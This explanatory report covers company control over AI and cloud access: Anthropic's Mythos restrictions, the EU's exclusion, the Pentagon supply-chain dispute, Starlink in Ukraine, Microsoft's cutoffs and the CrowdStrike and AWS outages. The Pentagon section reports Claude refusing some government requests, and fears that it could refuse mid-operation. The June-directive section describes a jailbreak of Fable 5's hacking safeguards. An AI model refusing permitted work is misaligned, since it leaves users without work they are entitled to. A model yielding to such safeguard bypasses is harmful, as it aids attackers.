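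The countries included India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to The Free Press Journal, which cites a *Financial Times* list of recipients that includes Samsung, NATO, ENISA and SWIFT. Farrell and Newman had used SWIFT to show how states exploit a hub. SWIFT now relied on a private company's permission to search its own software for flaws with the best available model.

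After the offer was announced, ENISA and Anthropic still had to agree on conditions for access, and in June a US export order shut off foreign access to the newer Mythos 5. ENISA began testing that model only in September, more than three months after the offer. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that Anthropic by then had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. Britain's institute, which had been among the first foreign testers, did not get 5.1 either.

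In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing's single list with three tiers of access. Security teams can now apply, which is an improvement on waiting for the company to contact them, but Anthropic still decides on the applications. In December it made Mythos 5.2 available to vetted US public-sector cybersecurity teams through a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

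Nobody outside Anthropic could overrule a refusal on the merits. Neither of its Glasswing announcements describes an appeal process or promises to give reasons to organisations it turns down. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* notes that the EU's AI Act has no mechanism to make an American company share its most powerful model. The Act does let the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to inspect it, with enforcement from August 2026. But this power covers only models on the European market, and inspecting a model is different from using it to repair a power company's software.

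### What exclusion cost Europe

The EU was in a different position from the government in the invented example. European ministries did not run on Mythos, so being refused access did not disrupt their existing systems. However, they lacked a new means of defence that others had, and they knew that attackers might soon have a similar tool.

Some participants' results suggest what those without access were missing. Booz Allen, an American government contractor, said that one analyst using Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems, spread over 138 code repositories, in 12 days, and that such a review used to take a larger team several months. By July, some of the pilot's participants had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws. unwire.hk points out that the participants counted these themselves, and that Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many had been fixed.

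Europe still got part of the benefit. When a partner repairs a flaw in a web browser, every user can install the repair, including a bank in Milan that never had access to Mythos. But nobody at Microsoft or Apple will check the bank's own software, and banks often run old programs that no one else uses. The bank can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about. How much an excluded state lost therefore depended on how much of its critical software it had written itself.

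OpenAI's offer gave the EU something like the ready substitute in the invented example. TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.5 performed similarly to Mythos on cyber tasks. The French developer Mistral was also discussing a cybersecurity model with European banks, according to Semafor. Anthropic offered ENISA access less than three weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The timing suggests that competition helped, but the Commission, the central bank and the finance ministers were all pressing Anthropic in the same weeks, so it is hard to say what persuaded the company.

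ENISA still had to negotiate at length, even though it had a substitute. One point in dispute was how far Anthropic could see into EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Supplying the model could thus give the company the kind of view into a customer's affairs that Farrell and Newman describe. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA could use the model only for defence. Meanwhile, OpenAI had given the agency GPT-5.6-Cyber and its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, according to Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, so ENISA ended up with two American suppliers.

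### Was the restriction justified?

Anthropic justified restricting Mythos on the grounds that finding a software flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. In June the company expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. An early start would let defenders repair the most important software first, but general release would have given attackers the same start. Anthropic said it did not have safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either.

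The early results support the first half of this argument, since the original partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. It is less clear how dangerous wider access would have been. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. But recognising an already announced flaw is much easier than searching a whole operating system for new ones, so his result doesn't show that small models could have replaced Mythos. By June, Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* (2026) described the early fears that the model would enable attacks as seemingly overstated.

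The Next Web also reports that a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day it launched, despite the restriction. If GPT-5.5 matched Mythos by May, the head start over other developers was closer to one month than to six. But OpenAI also vetted the users of its cyber models, so attackers did not necessarily catch up when OpenAI did.

Even a sound safety case does not settle who should receive access. With only fifty organisations included, someone had to decide that an American bank would be among the first and Finland's cybersecurity agency would not. Anthropic offered the figure of 100 million people as an estimate for most partners, not as a minimum, but a rule of this kind would favour companies whose software is used everywhere, and no hospital system in a country of five million could satisfy it. The rule is sensible if the aim is to protect the most people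 with the fewest users, but a small country's government aims to protect its own people.

Critics therefore said that Anthropic was making foreign policy. It had decided which countries' institutions could strengthen their defences first, and the EU had to send officials to San Francisco much as it might to a foreign capital. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that restricting advanced models does more harm than good in the long run. Two of its reasons are that restrictions concentrate power and that countries which fear losing American AI will probably turn to Chinese suppliers. The second reason applies mainly to restrictions by the US government, since a country that one American company turns away can try another.

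The charge is partly right. Anthropic drew up the list, but the US government was closely involved from the start. Anthropic's April announcement said that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. The company prepared the June expansion in close collaboration with American officials, and a cabinet member discussed access with the Japanese banks. By July it was coordinating wider access for international partners with the government, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). So some of the foreign policy was Washington's. That would not have reassured the Commission, which had no vote at Anthropic or in Washington. Companies answer to the laws of the countries they operate in, but Lowy Institute's *Power dilution and the AI chokepoint* observes that no authority above states enforces rules between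 them.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Access to Mythos affected how well states could prepare for possible attacks, but in Ukraine a company's decision affected a battle already under way. In September 2022, while Ukrainian troops were retaking territory in the south, Elon Musk told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including part of the Kherson region. Reuters reported this, citing three people familiar with the order, in an investigation that also ran in the Deccan Herald as *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025).

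Engineers switched off at least a hundred Starlink terminals, according to Brovko's *Elon Musk ordered Starlink to be turned off*. Surveillance drones lost their connection, as did artillery units that used Starlink to aim, according to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025). This disrupted a Ukrainian plan to encircle Russian troops near the town of Beryslav, though Ukraine still retook the town in November 2022. The account of the shutdown and its effects comes from a single Reuters investigation, so the outlets that repeated it don't independently confirm it. SpaceX told Reuters that its reporting was inaccurate, but did not say which part.

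People often confuse the Kherson order with an episode off Crimea the same year, when Ukrainian sea drones carrying explosives lost their connection on the way to the Russian fleet and washed ashore. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered coverage turned off. He later corrected this, saying that coverage had never been on there and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to enable it because he thought the attack would cause a major war. In September 2023, Musk gave another reason, that US sanctions barred service in occupied Crimea without special permission (Snopes, 2023).

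Both reasons may have played a part. If the sanctions did bar the service, however, Musk's views on escalation would have mattered only if he was willing to ask Washington for permission. If Reuters' sources are right, Musk appears to have given the Kherson order on his own judgment, since they describe an instruction from him and no government order. Ukraine had no standing to compel him in either case, as Gupta (2026) notes in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*.

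Its army also could not quickly launch its own satellites. The monthly price of a hundred terminals is tiny compared with the value of an encirclement, so the ratio of losses was far higher than 20 to 1. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), commercial technology lets soldiers near the front make more decisions themselves, but it also makes the whole army depend on a few companies for computing, surveillance and analysis.

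### Microsoft's three disputes

Microsoft faced three disputes of this kind in 2025 and chose to withdraw a service under its own rules in only one of them. In August, *The Guardian* and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and said in September that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the unit's cloud and AI services. Brad Smith, the company's president, explained that Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians and said the company had checked its own business records without reading the customer's data.

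No government is known to have asked Microsoft to stop serving the Israeli military unit, but journalists, employees and campaigners had. The effect on Israel was probably modest. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's cloud within days of the first story and planned to use Amazon's. Microsoft also kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

More than 120 states have joined the International Criminal Court. In February 2025, after the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, replied that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. But Microsoft acknowledged that the sanctioned official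 had been disconnected, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout.

Both versions of events can be true if the prosecutor lost his email account while the rest of the court kept its service. The sanctions explain why he was disconnected, but it is unclear from Microsoft's statement whether the company or the court closed the account. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. Regardless of what Microsoft had switched off, the court's members had seen that a US order could affect a prosecutor's email in The Hague.

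Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner with Russian backing, after the EU included the company in a new round of sanctions on 18 July 2025. Nayara owns about 8% of India's refining capacity and about 7% of the country's filling stations. According to S&P Global, it complained that the decision rested on Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. The complaint is reasonable, since EU law does not apply in India, but Microsoft does a lot of business in Europe and had to worry about breaking the law there.

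Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, which issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing, and the court closed the case but left Nayara free to return if the trouble recurred (Rediff, 2025). The court therefore never ruled on whether Microsoft had read the sanctions correctly. Microsoft said it was committed to supporting its customers in India and was in discussions with the EU, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. Those discussions may have contributed as much as the lawsuit to Microsoft's decision to restore the services.

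The refinery did cut back its operations, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions. The lack of ships did more damage than the few days without email. Nayara could also turn to a court with authority over the supplier's local business, which neither Ukraine's army nor ENISA could do.

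In the Khan and Nayara disputes, Microsoft could point to a published sanctions list. According to Gupta, Planet Labs, an American satellite imagery company, announced in 2026 that it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request. An informal request is harder for a foreign customer to fight than a sanctions order, because the company can say it is only cooperating with its government and the government can say the company made its own decision.

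## Who prevails when a firm and its home government disagree

When a government asks one of its own firms for a favour, as the White House did when it asked Planet Labs to withhold images, outsiders rarely learn whether the firm could have refused. Anthropic refused the Pentagon in 2026, and the lawsuits that followed put some of the two sides' private emails into the court record. The dispute is probably the best test so far of the claim that large technology companies now rank beside states.

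### The technopolar thesis and its critics

Scholars often describe the international order as unipolar, bipolar or multipolar, depending on whether one, two or several states hold most of the power. In 2021 Ian Bremmer, who founded the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argued that this count now had to include companies, and he called the change a "technopolar moment". He said a handful of technology firms rivalled states for influence because they exercised a form of sovereignty over digital space, where they wrote and enforced the rules.

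In 2021, Bremmer thought the relationship between technology firms and states could develop in three ways. The internet might fragment, with firms serving the states where they were based. Firms might take control of digital space from governments and become truly global. Or a technical elite might take over the public services that states once provided. In *The Technopolar Paradox*, Bremmer (2025) concluded that none of these outcomes had fully occurred. The United States had become more technopolar, with private owners shaping national policy, while the Chinese state had taken full control of its technology sector. Most other countries were under pressure to align with either the United States or China.

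In 2021 some technology founders hoped to make the state obsolete. Bremmer's revised thesis was that by 2025, companies working on AI, rockets and other frontier technologies needed state backing so badly that their owners had more to gain from capturing the state than from escaping it. His main example was Elon Musk, who spent nearly $300 million to help elect Donald Trump and a Republican Congress in 2024. Musk then kept his companies while running a government office that purged tens of thousands of civil servants. Bremmer warned that the alliance was transactional and might fray. Within weeks Musk had left the government and was quarrelling with the president in public.

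The opposing view starts from the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state by its monopoly over the legitimate use of force. Companies have no courts, police or armies. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) cites a 2023 paper by Coroado, which argues that big technology companies are unlikely to replace states because economic power does not necessarily come with the aim or the means of replacing political power. Singh and Reuel also list ways a government can weaken an AI firm, such as restricting its exports or its supply of chips and electricity.

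The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Coroado accepts that very rich companies may capture governments or at times ignore them, and Bremmer does not claim that a company could defeat an army. They differ over what happens when a firm and its government want different things and neither gives way. A reasonable test for that situation is Weber's definition of power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance.

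Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial* (2026) that governments hesitate to rein in technology firms because they need them for economic growth and national security. They hesitate even though, as she notes, scholars have called these firms "new governors" with agendas of their own. If she is right, a government might be able to crush a leading firm but hold back because doing so would also hurt the country.

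### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it a contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treats these facts as undisputed in its August ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

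Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this use and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that surveillance law was out of date because AI allows kinds of monitoring that lawmakers had not foreseen. If so, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would do little to prevent such monitoring.

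The Pentagon argued that the law already sets the limits on what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add to them. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, said that many of its other vendors had never raised such concerns, and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. The Pentagon also worried that Claude might refuse a task in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was still defending its position on CNBC in November. He said that the military's suppliers build weapons, and that Anthropic's terms forbid using its software for weapons development or battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ban he described is much wider than the two restrictions in the court record.

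The Pentagon's argument is a good reason not to buy Claude, since an army can reasonably insist on tools that its own commanders control. But the government did much more than stop buying it.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with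 the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth's announcement, taken literally, could have destroyed Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which supply most of the company's computing power, both sell to the military. They would have had to choose between the Pentagon and a large customer, and Anthropic might have lost the computers that run Claude.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The government had normally reserved this label for firms tied to foreign adversaries and had never applied it to an American company. Challenges under one of the laws must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results.

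| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose tampering counts as a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Ruling | Unlawful (California, 27 August) | Lawful (D.C. Circuit, 25 September) |

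The California judge, Rita Lin, thought the security rationale was a pretext. On 2 March, after Hegseth had announced the designation, Michael wrote the four-page memo justifying it. On 4 March he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, although he had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. He also told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but had dropped this claim a week later, after Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot alter, watch or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

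In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk without requiring malicious intent. The judges found it enough that the company trains restrictions into Claude, that Claude had refused some requests from government users, and that a disagreement had arisen over its use in a military operation abroad. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court also relied on the company's ability, in theory, to change the model through updates. The third judge dissented and, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

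The courts drew different conclusions from much the same history. Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency on a fix. The disagreement over the military operation began with an Anthropic executive's remark to a contractor, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Lin considered both problems minor and resolved, while the appeals judges saw in them reasons why a commander might not trust Claude next time. Both readings are defensible, but only Lin's explains why the government wanted to stop companies from dealing with Anthropic even when they had no military software at stake.

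The California ruling blocks two broad measures, Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on all business with defence contractors, but even in that ruling Lin said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The surviving designation lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they warn that the decision would let any administration punish a company that falls out of favour.

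On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case anyway, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. By late November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case.

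Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost the government as a customer. The company says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but the dispute evidently did not deter investors. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market listing yet. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing by Harris and Cho, reports that more people also started using Claude after the dispute began.

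Anthropic never signed, but the Pentagon did not need it to. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems, and a January memo from Hegseth requires every AI contract to allow any lawful use. Anthropic's refusal therefore changed who supplied the military, but probably not what the military could do. By Weber's test the government prevailed on military use, though it has so far failed to make an example of the company.

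### The White House and Mythos

While the Pentagon was trying to get rid of Anthropic, other parts of the government wanted more of its newest model, Mythos Preview. In April, eight weeks after the Pentagon had called Anthropic a threat to national security, the White House objected to the company's plan to let about 70 more organisations use the model. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report, gives two reasons for the objection. Officials worried about security, and some also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many new users without hampering the government's own use of the model.

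The report describes an objection, not a legal order, but Anthropic did not announce a large expansion until June, after working with officials on the list. It is hard to know how much the objection mattered, because some of the president's AI advisers suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and would have limited the rollout anyway.

### The June directive

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to let the government vet their most advanced models for up to a month before release. Taking part was voluntary. The following week Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5 with safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. Mythos 5 is the successor to Mythos Preview.

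At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter in which the US government, citing national security powers, ordered it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied both inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. By 10:30 that evening, the Associated Press was reporting that both models were offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The Associated Press called the directive the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models.

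CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic said it could only be sure of complying if it disabled both models for everyone, presumably because the ban depended on nationality, not location. A company can block connections from France, but this would not stop a French student in Boston, and it would wrongly stop an American on holiday in Paris. AI firms do not normally check passports. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to start checking users' nationality.

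The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that someone had shown the government a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read a specific piece of software and fix its flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. If that was the whole basis, the government took a product from hundreds of millions of people with little justification. But Anthropic had mostly heard about the evidence by word of mouth and had an obvious interest in the outcome, and the government may have known more than it said.

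Anthropic's older models stayed available, and some organisations kept Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that two American companies, Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos, confirmed they still had it. ENISA, which Anthropic had just invited to join the programme, learned that it would not get access. Anthropic did not explain how it decided who could keep the older model. So even while carrying out a government order, the company kept some power over who was left without protection.

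The government had made no exception for allies. Cyber defenders in partner countries lost access to the new models, and so did foreign staff at American companies. The ban also covered Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a group of trusted American companies and agencies. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the directive entirely, and Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide again the next day. Foreign access to Mythos 5, including ENISA's, returned more slowly because Anthropic continued to coordinate it with the government.

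No court reviewed the directive during the 18 days it lasted. Anthropic called it unfair but complied within about five hours. On this evidence, the strong form of the technopolar thesis is wrong for AI firms in the United States, because a company equal in power to its government could have resisted, or at least delayed complying.

The order worked so quickly because Anthropic runs these models on machines it controls. The US government could not have recalled an open-weight model in this way, though it could still have punished the developer.

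Bradford's account helps to explain why the government used its power and then gave up most of the restriction within three weeks. Chatham House attributes the reversals to competing motives, including fear that China might get the best models and a general reluctance to hold back American companies. The government had also spent months trying to persuade the world to build on American AI.

### How China controls its firms

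In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the internet company Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. His payments company, Ant Group, was about to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. Regulators summoned Ma, and the listing collapsed two days before trading was due to start. Bremmer writes that Beijing has had full control over China's technology sector since this crackdown, and that even the largest Chinese firms now operate at President Xi Jinping's discretion.

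The US government treated Anthropic very differently. The company's chief executive criticised the government in public for months, sued it and won in one of two courts. Anthropic went public while its appeal was pending. The day after the listing, when the shares had already fallen back towards their offer price, a Pentagon official called the company a supply-chain risk on television, but nobody stopped the sale. Both governments can halt a firm, but in the United States the firm can make the government give its reasons to a judge, who sometimes rejects them.

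Adam Segal, who studies technology and security at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, agrees in *The AI Balance of Power* that the Chinese Communist Party is in command. He notes that the party's interests and those of the firms do not always coincide, but he counts the stability of their relationship among China's advantages. He may be right, since a Chinese firm at least has a good idea of what will get it into trouble, whereas Anthropic went from partner to threat in three days. But the public record on China is thinner. A Chinese firm that persuades officials to drop a rule will not do it in open court, so the party's control may look more complete than it is.

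### Lobbying and reliance

Public disputes are a biased sample because they happen when private bargaining fails, while a company that gets its way quietly leaves little to study. The executive order of 2 June is a partial exception. An earlier version would reportedly have asked developers to submit models 90 days before release. According to Chatham House, this was reduced to 30 days after lobbying. The government had settled for voluntary notice in ordinary times, but ten days after the order it showed that it could shut down a model overnight.

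Bremmer's revised thesis, that technology owners gain power by capturing the state, therefore holds up better than the original. It is also consistent with Anthropic's case, since Bremmer says that the "politically endorsed" parts of the industry enjoy protection, and Anthropic was plainly not endorsed. In an internal memo reported in March, Amodei blamed this partly on the company's failure to support Trump. But endorsement is a weak sort of sovereignty because a president can withdraw it, as happened to Musk after one quarrel, though he had as much of it as anyone.

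The government does rely on the firms. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. In April the White House budget office was reportedly writing rules to let more agencies use Mythos, and Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use it in cyber operations against adversaries. Singh and Reuel argue that states and firms strengthen and weaken each other at the same time. That description fits, but it does not help much in predicting who will win a particular dispute.

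The government also relies on AI companies for expertise. In April, Collin Burns, a researcher from Anthropic, was about to lead a government office that evaluates advanced models, until the White House changed course. One of the *Journal*'s sources said that officials did not want someone from a leading AI company in a job that required working closely with those companies. Their reluctance is understandable, but most people who understand these models well work for the firms that make them.

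The firms' products had also become important enough for governments to negotiate over. Chatham House reports that at the G7 in June there were attempts to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable AI. Such a scheme would let states decide by agreement who gets access to a company's product, so it is at least as much evidence that governments have authority over AI companies as that the companies have become their equals.

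### Stopping a firm and replacing it

The government stopped Anthropic's newest models in an evening with one letter, but the Pentagon took much longer to replace Claude. In early March it gave its units 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 11 September it had still not finished moving its classified AI work, though it was poised to do so by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon therefore depended for about half a year on a supplier that it had publicly declared a danger.

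The government could switch suppliers only because other American firms were willing to sell, since it has no frontier model of its own. Segal puts federal spending on AI research outside defence at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, against more than $109 billion of private investment in the United States in 2024. Including military research and comparing the same year would not plausibly close the gap.

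The Pentagon was thus in a strong position partly because the AI industry was divided. Hegseth could tell Amodei that he had many other vendors. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same two restrictions, he would have had to accept them, fight with worse software or try to compel one of the firms. Some employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, in their personal capacities, but their employers took the contracts. A further directive, on 5 June, required agencies to end contracts with any AI company that limits how the government uses its technology. The next firm that considers refusing therefore has more to lose, but the government would also have fewer firms to turn to if several refused at once.

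Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act but never did, so nobody knows whether an order would have worked or survived in court. It could perhaps have obtained the existing Claude without its contractual restrictions. Making Anthropic's researchers build the next version with any enthusiasm would have been much harder, and the existing model would soon have lost its value because the leading model changes every few weeks.

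Dependent states are in a worse position on both counts. They can act against a foreign firm within their own borders, as Brazil did when it blocked X. But blocking a service doesn't help a government that wants more access to it, as the EU did with Mythos. No European fine or ban could have secured that access in June, because the company was obeying its own government. Bremmer adds that foreign governments are increasingly reluctant to act against American technology firms because they fear how Washington would respond.

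European governments also could not easily find a replacement outside American control. ENISA's other supplier was OpenAI, which is subject to the same government. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the US government's request.

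## How shared AI and cloud services can make infrastructure fail together

In June 2026, a government order cut users off from Anthropic's newest models all at once. An ordinary software fault can cut off far more people by accident if enough of what they use depends on the same component.

### Ten payment systems

Suppose ten countries each run a national payment system that is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If the systems fail independently, the chance that all ten are down at a given moment is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is equivalent to about one second every three trillion years. Now suppose that all ten rely on one cloud provider and go down only when it does. All ten are then down together 1% of the time, because of what is called a common-mode failure.

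People in any one country would see no difference, because their own system would still be down 88 hours a year. Sharing would even reduce the number of hours when at least one country in the group has an outage, because all the outages would happen at the same time.

| | Ten separate systems | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of systems down | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one is down | 9.6% | 1% |
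| Chance that all ten are down | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |

Real payment systems fall between these extremes, but sharing even a little can remove most of the protection. If the shared provider causes only a tenth of each system's downtime, all ten are down together about 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. A planner who multiplied the ten probabilities as if the systems were independent would underestimate this risk by a factor of 10¹⁷.

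Simultaneous failures are harder to recover from because countries rely on each other for help. When one country's payment system fails, banks abroad can carry some of its traffic and foreign engineers can help repair it, but if ten countries' systems fail at once, all ten countries need the same engineers.

### A security update with one field too many

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells software called Falcon that monitors computers for signs of attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so that it can catch malicious programs that start early. A crash there stops the whole computer. CrowdStrike frequently sends Falcon new rules for recognising attacks, which it can do without changing the program.

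In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the program that applied the rules supplied only 20 values. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed the mismatch for five months because every such rule accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it. On 19 July a new rule required a specific value in that field. The program tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking tool had approved the rule because it was also designed for 21 values.

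CrowdStrike's faulty file was live for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. But the organisations that buy this kind of software tend to be ones many people depend on. Hospitals cancelled appointments, air travel was disrupted and television stations went off the air, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*.

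Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that were already crashing each time they restarted. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days later. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of about $5.4 billion.

CrowdStrike had sent the rule to all its customers at once. It now sends new rules to a small group first and widens the group if nothing goes wrong. If the first group had contained 1% of the computers that crashed, the fault would have brought down about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. But CrowdStrike sends rules quickly to stop new attacks, and a staged release makes later customers wait longer for protection.

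### An empty address record

A longer failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, began in its Northern Virginia region in October 2025. Programs there find an important database, DynamoDB, by looking up its address in DNS, the internet's directory. Amazon runs three copies of the program that updates these addresses, each in a separate location, so that updates continue if one fails.

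On the night of 19 October, one of the spare copies that Amazon kept for safety fell far behind. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that this copy had checked that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but the check was out of date by the time it acted, so it overwrote a newer list with its old one. A second copy, which was clearing away old lists, then deleted that list. This left the database with no address, and the automatic system couldn't repair the damage.

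Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but normal operation did not resume until about 14 and a half hours after the first error. The software that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with them while the database was unreachable. When it tried to re-establish contact with all of them, it fell so far behind that its attempts timed out before they could finish. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Delays in setting up network connections then made working machines fail their health checks, and the checking system took them out of service.

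The fault also spread beyond Virginia. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, an Amazon data-analysis service, could not run queries with their usual credentials in any region, because Redshift relied on a sign-in service in Virginia. Heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was crippled for hours and that Amazon's own video and music streaming failed. For nearly three hours, customers could not report problems through Amazon's support site. But servers that were already running kept running, and customers with copies of their database in other regions could still reach those copies.

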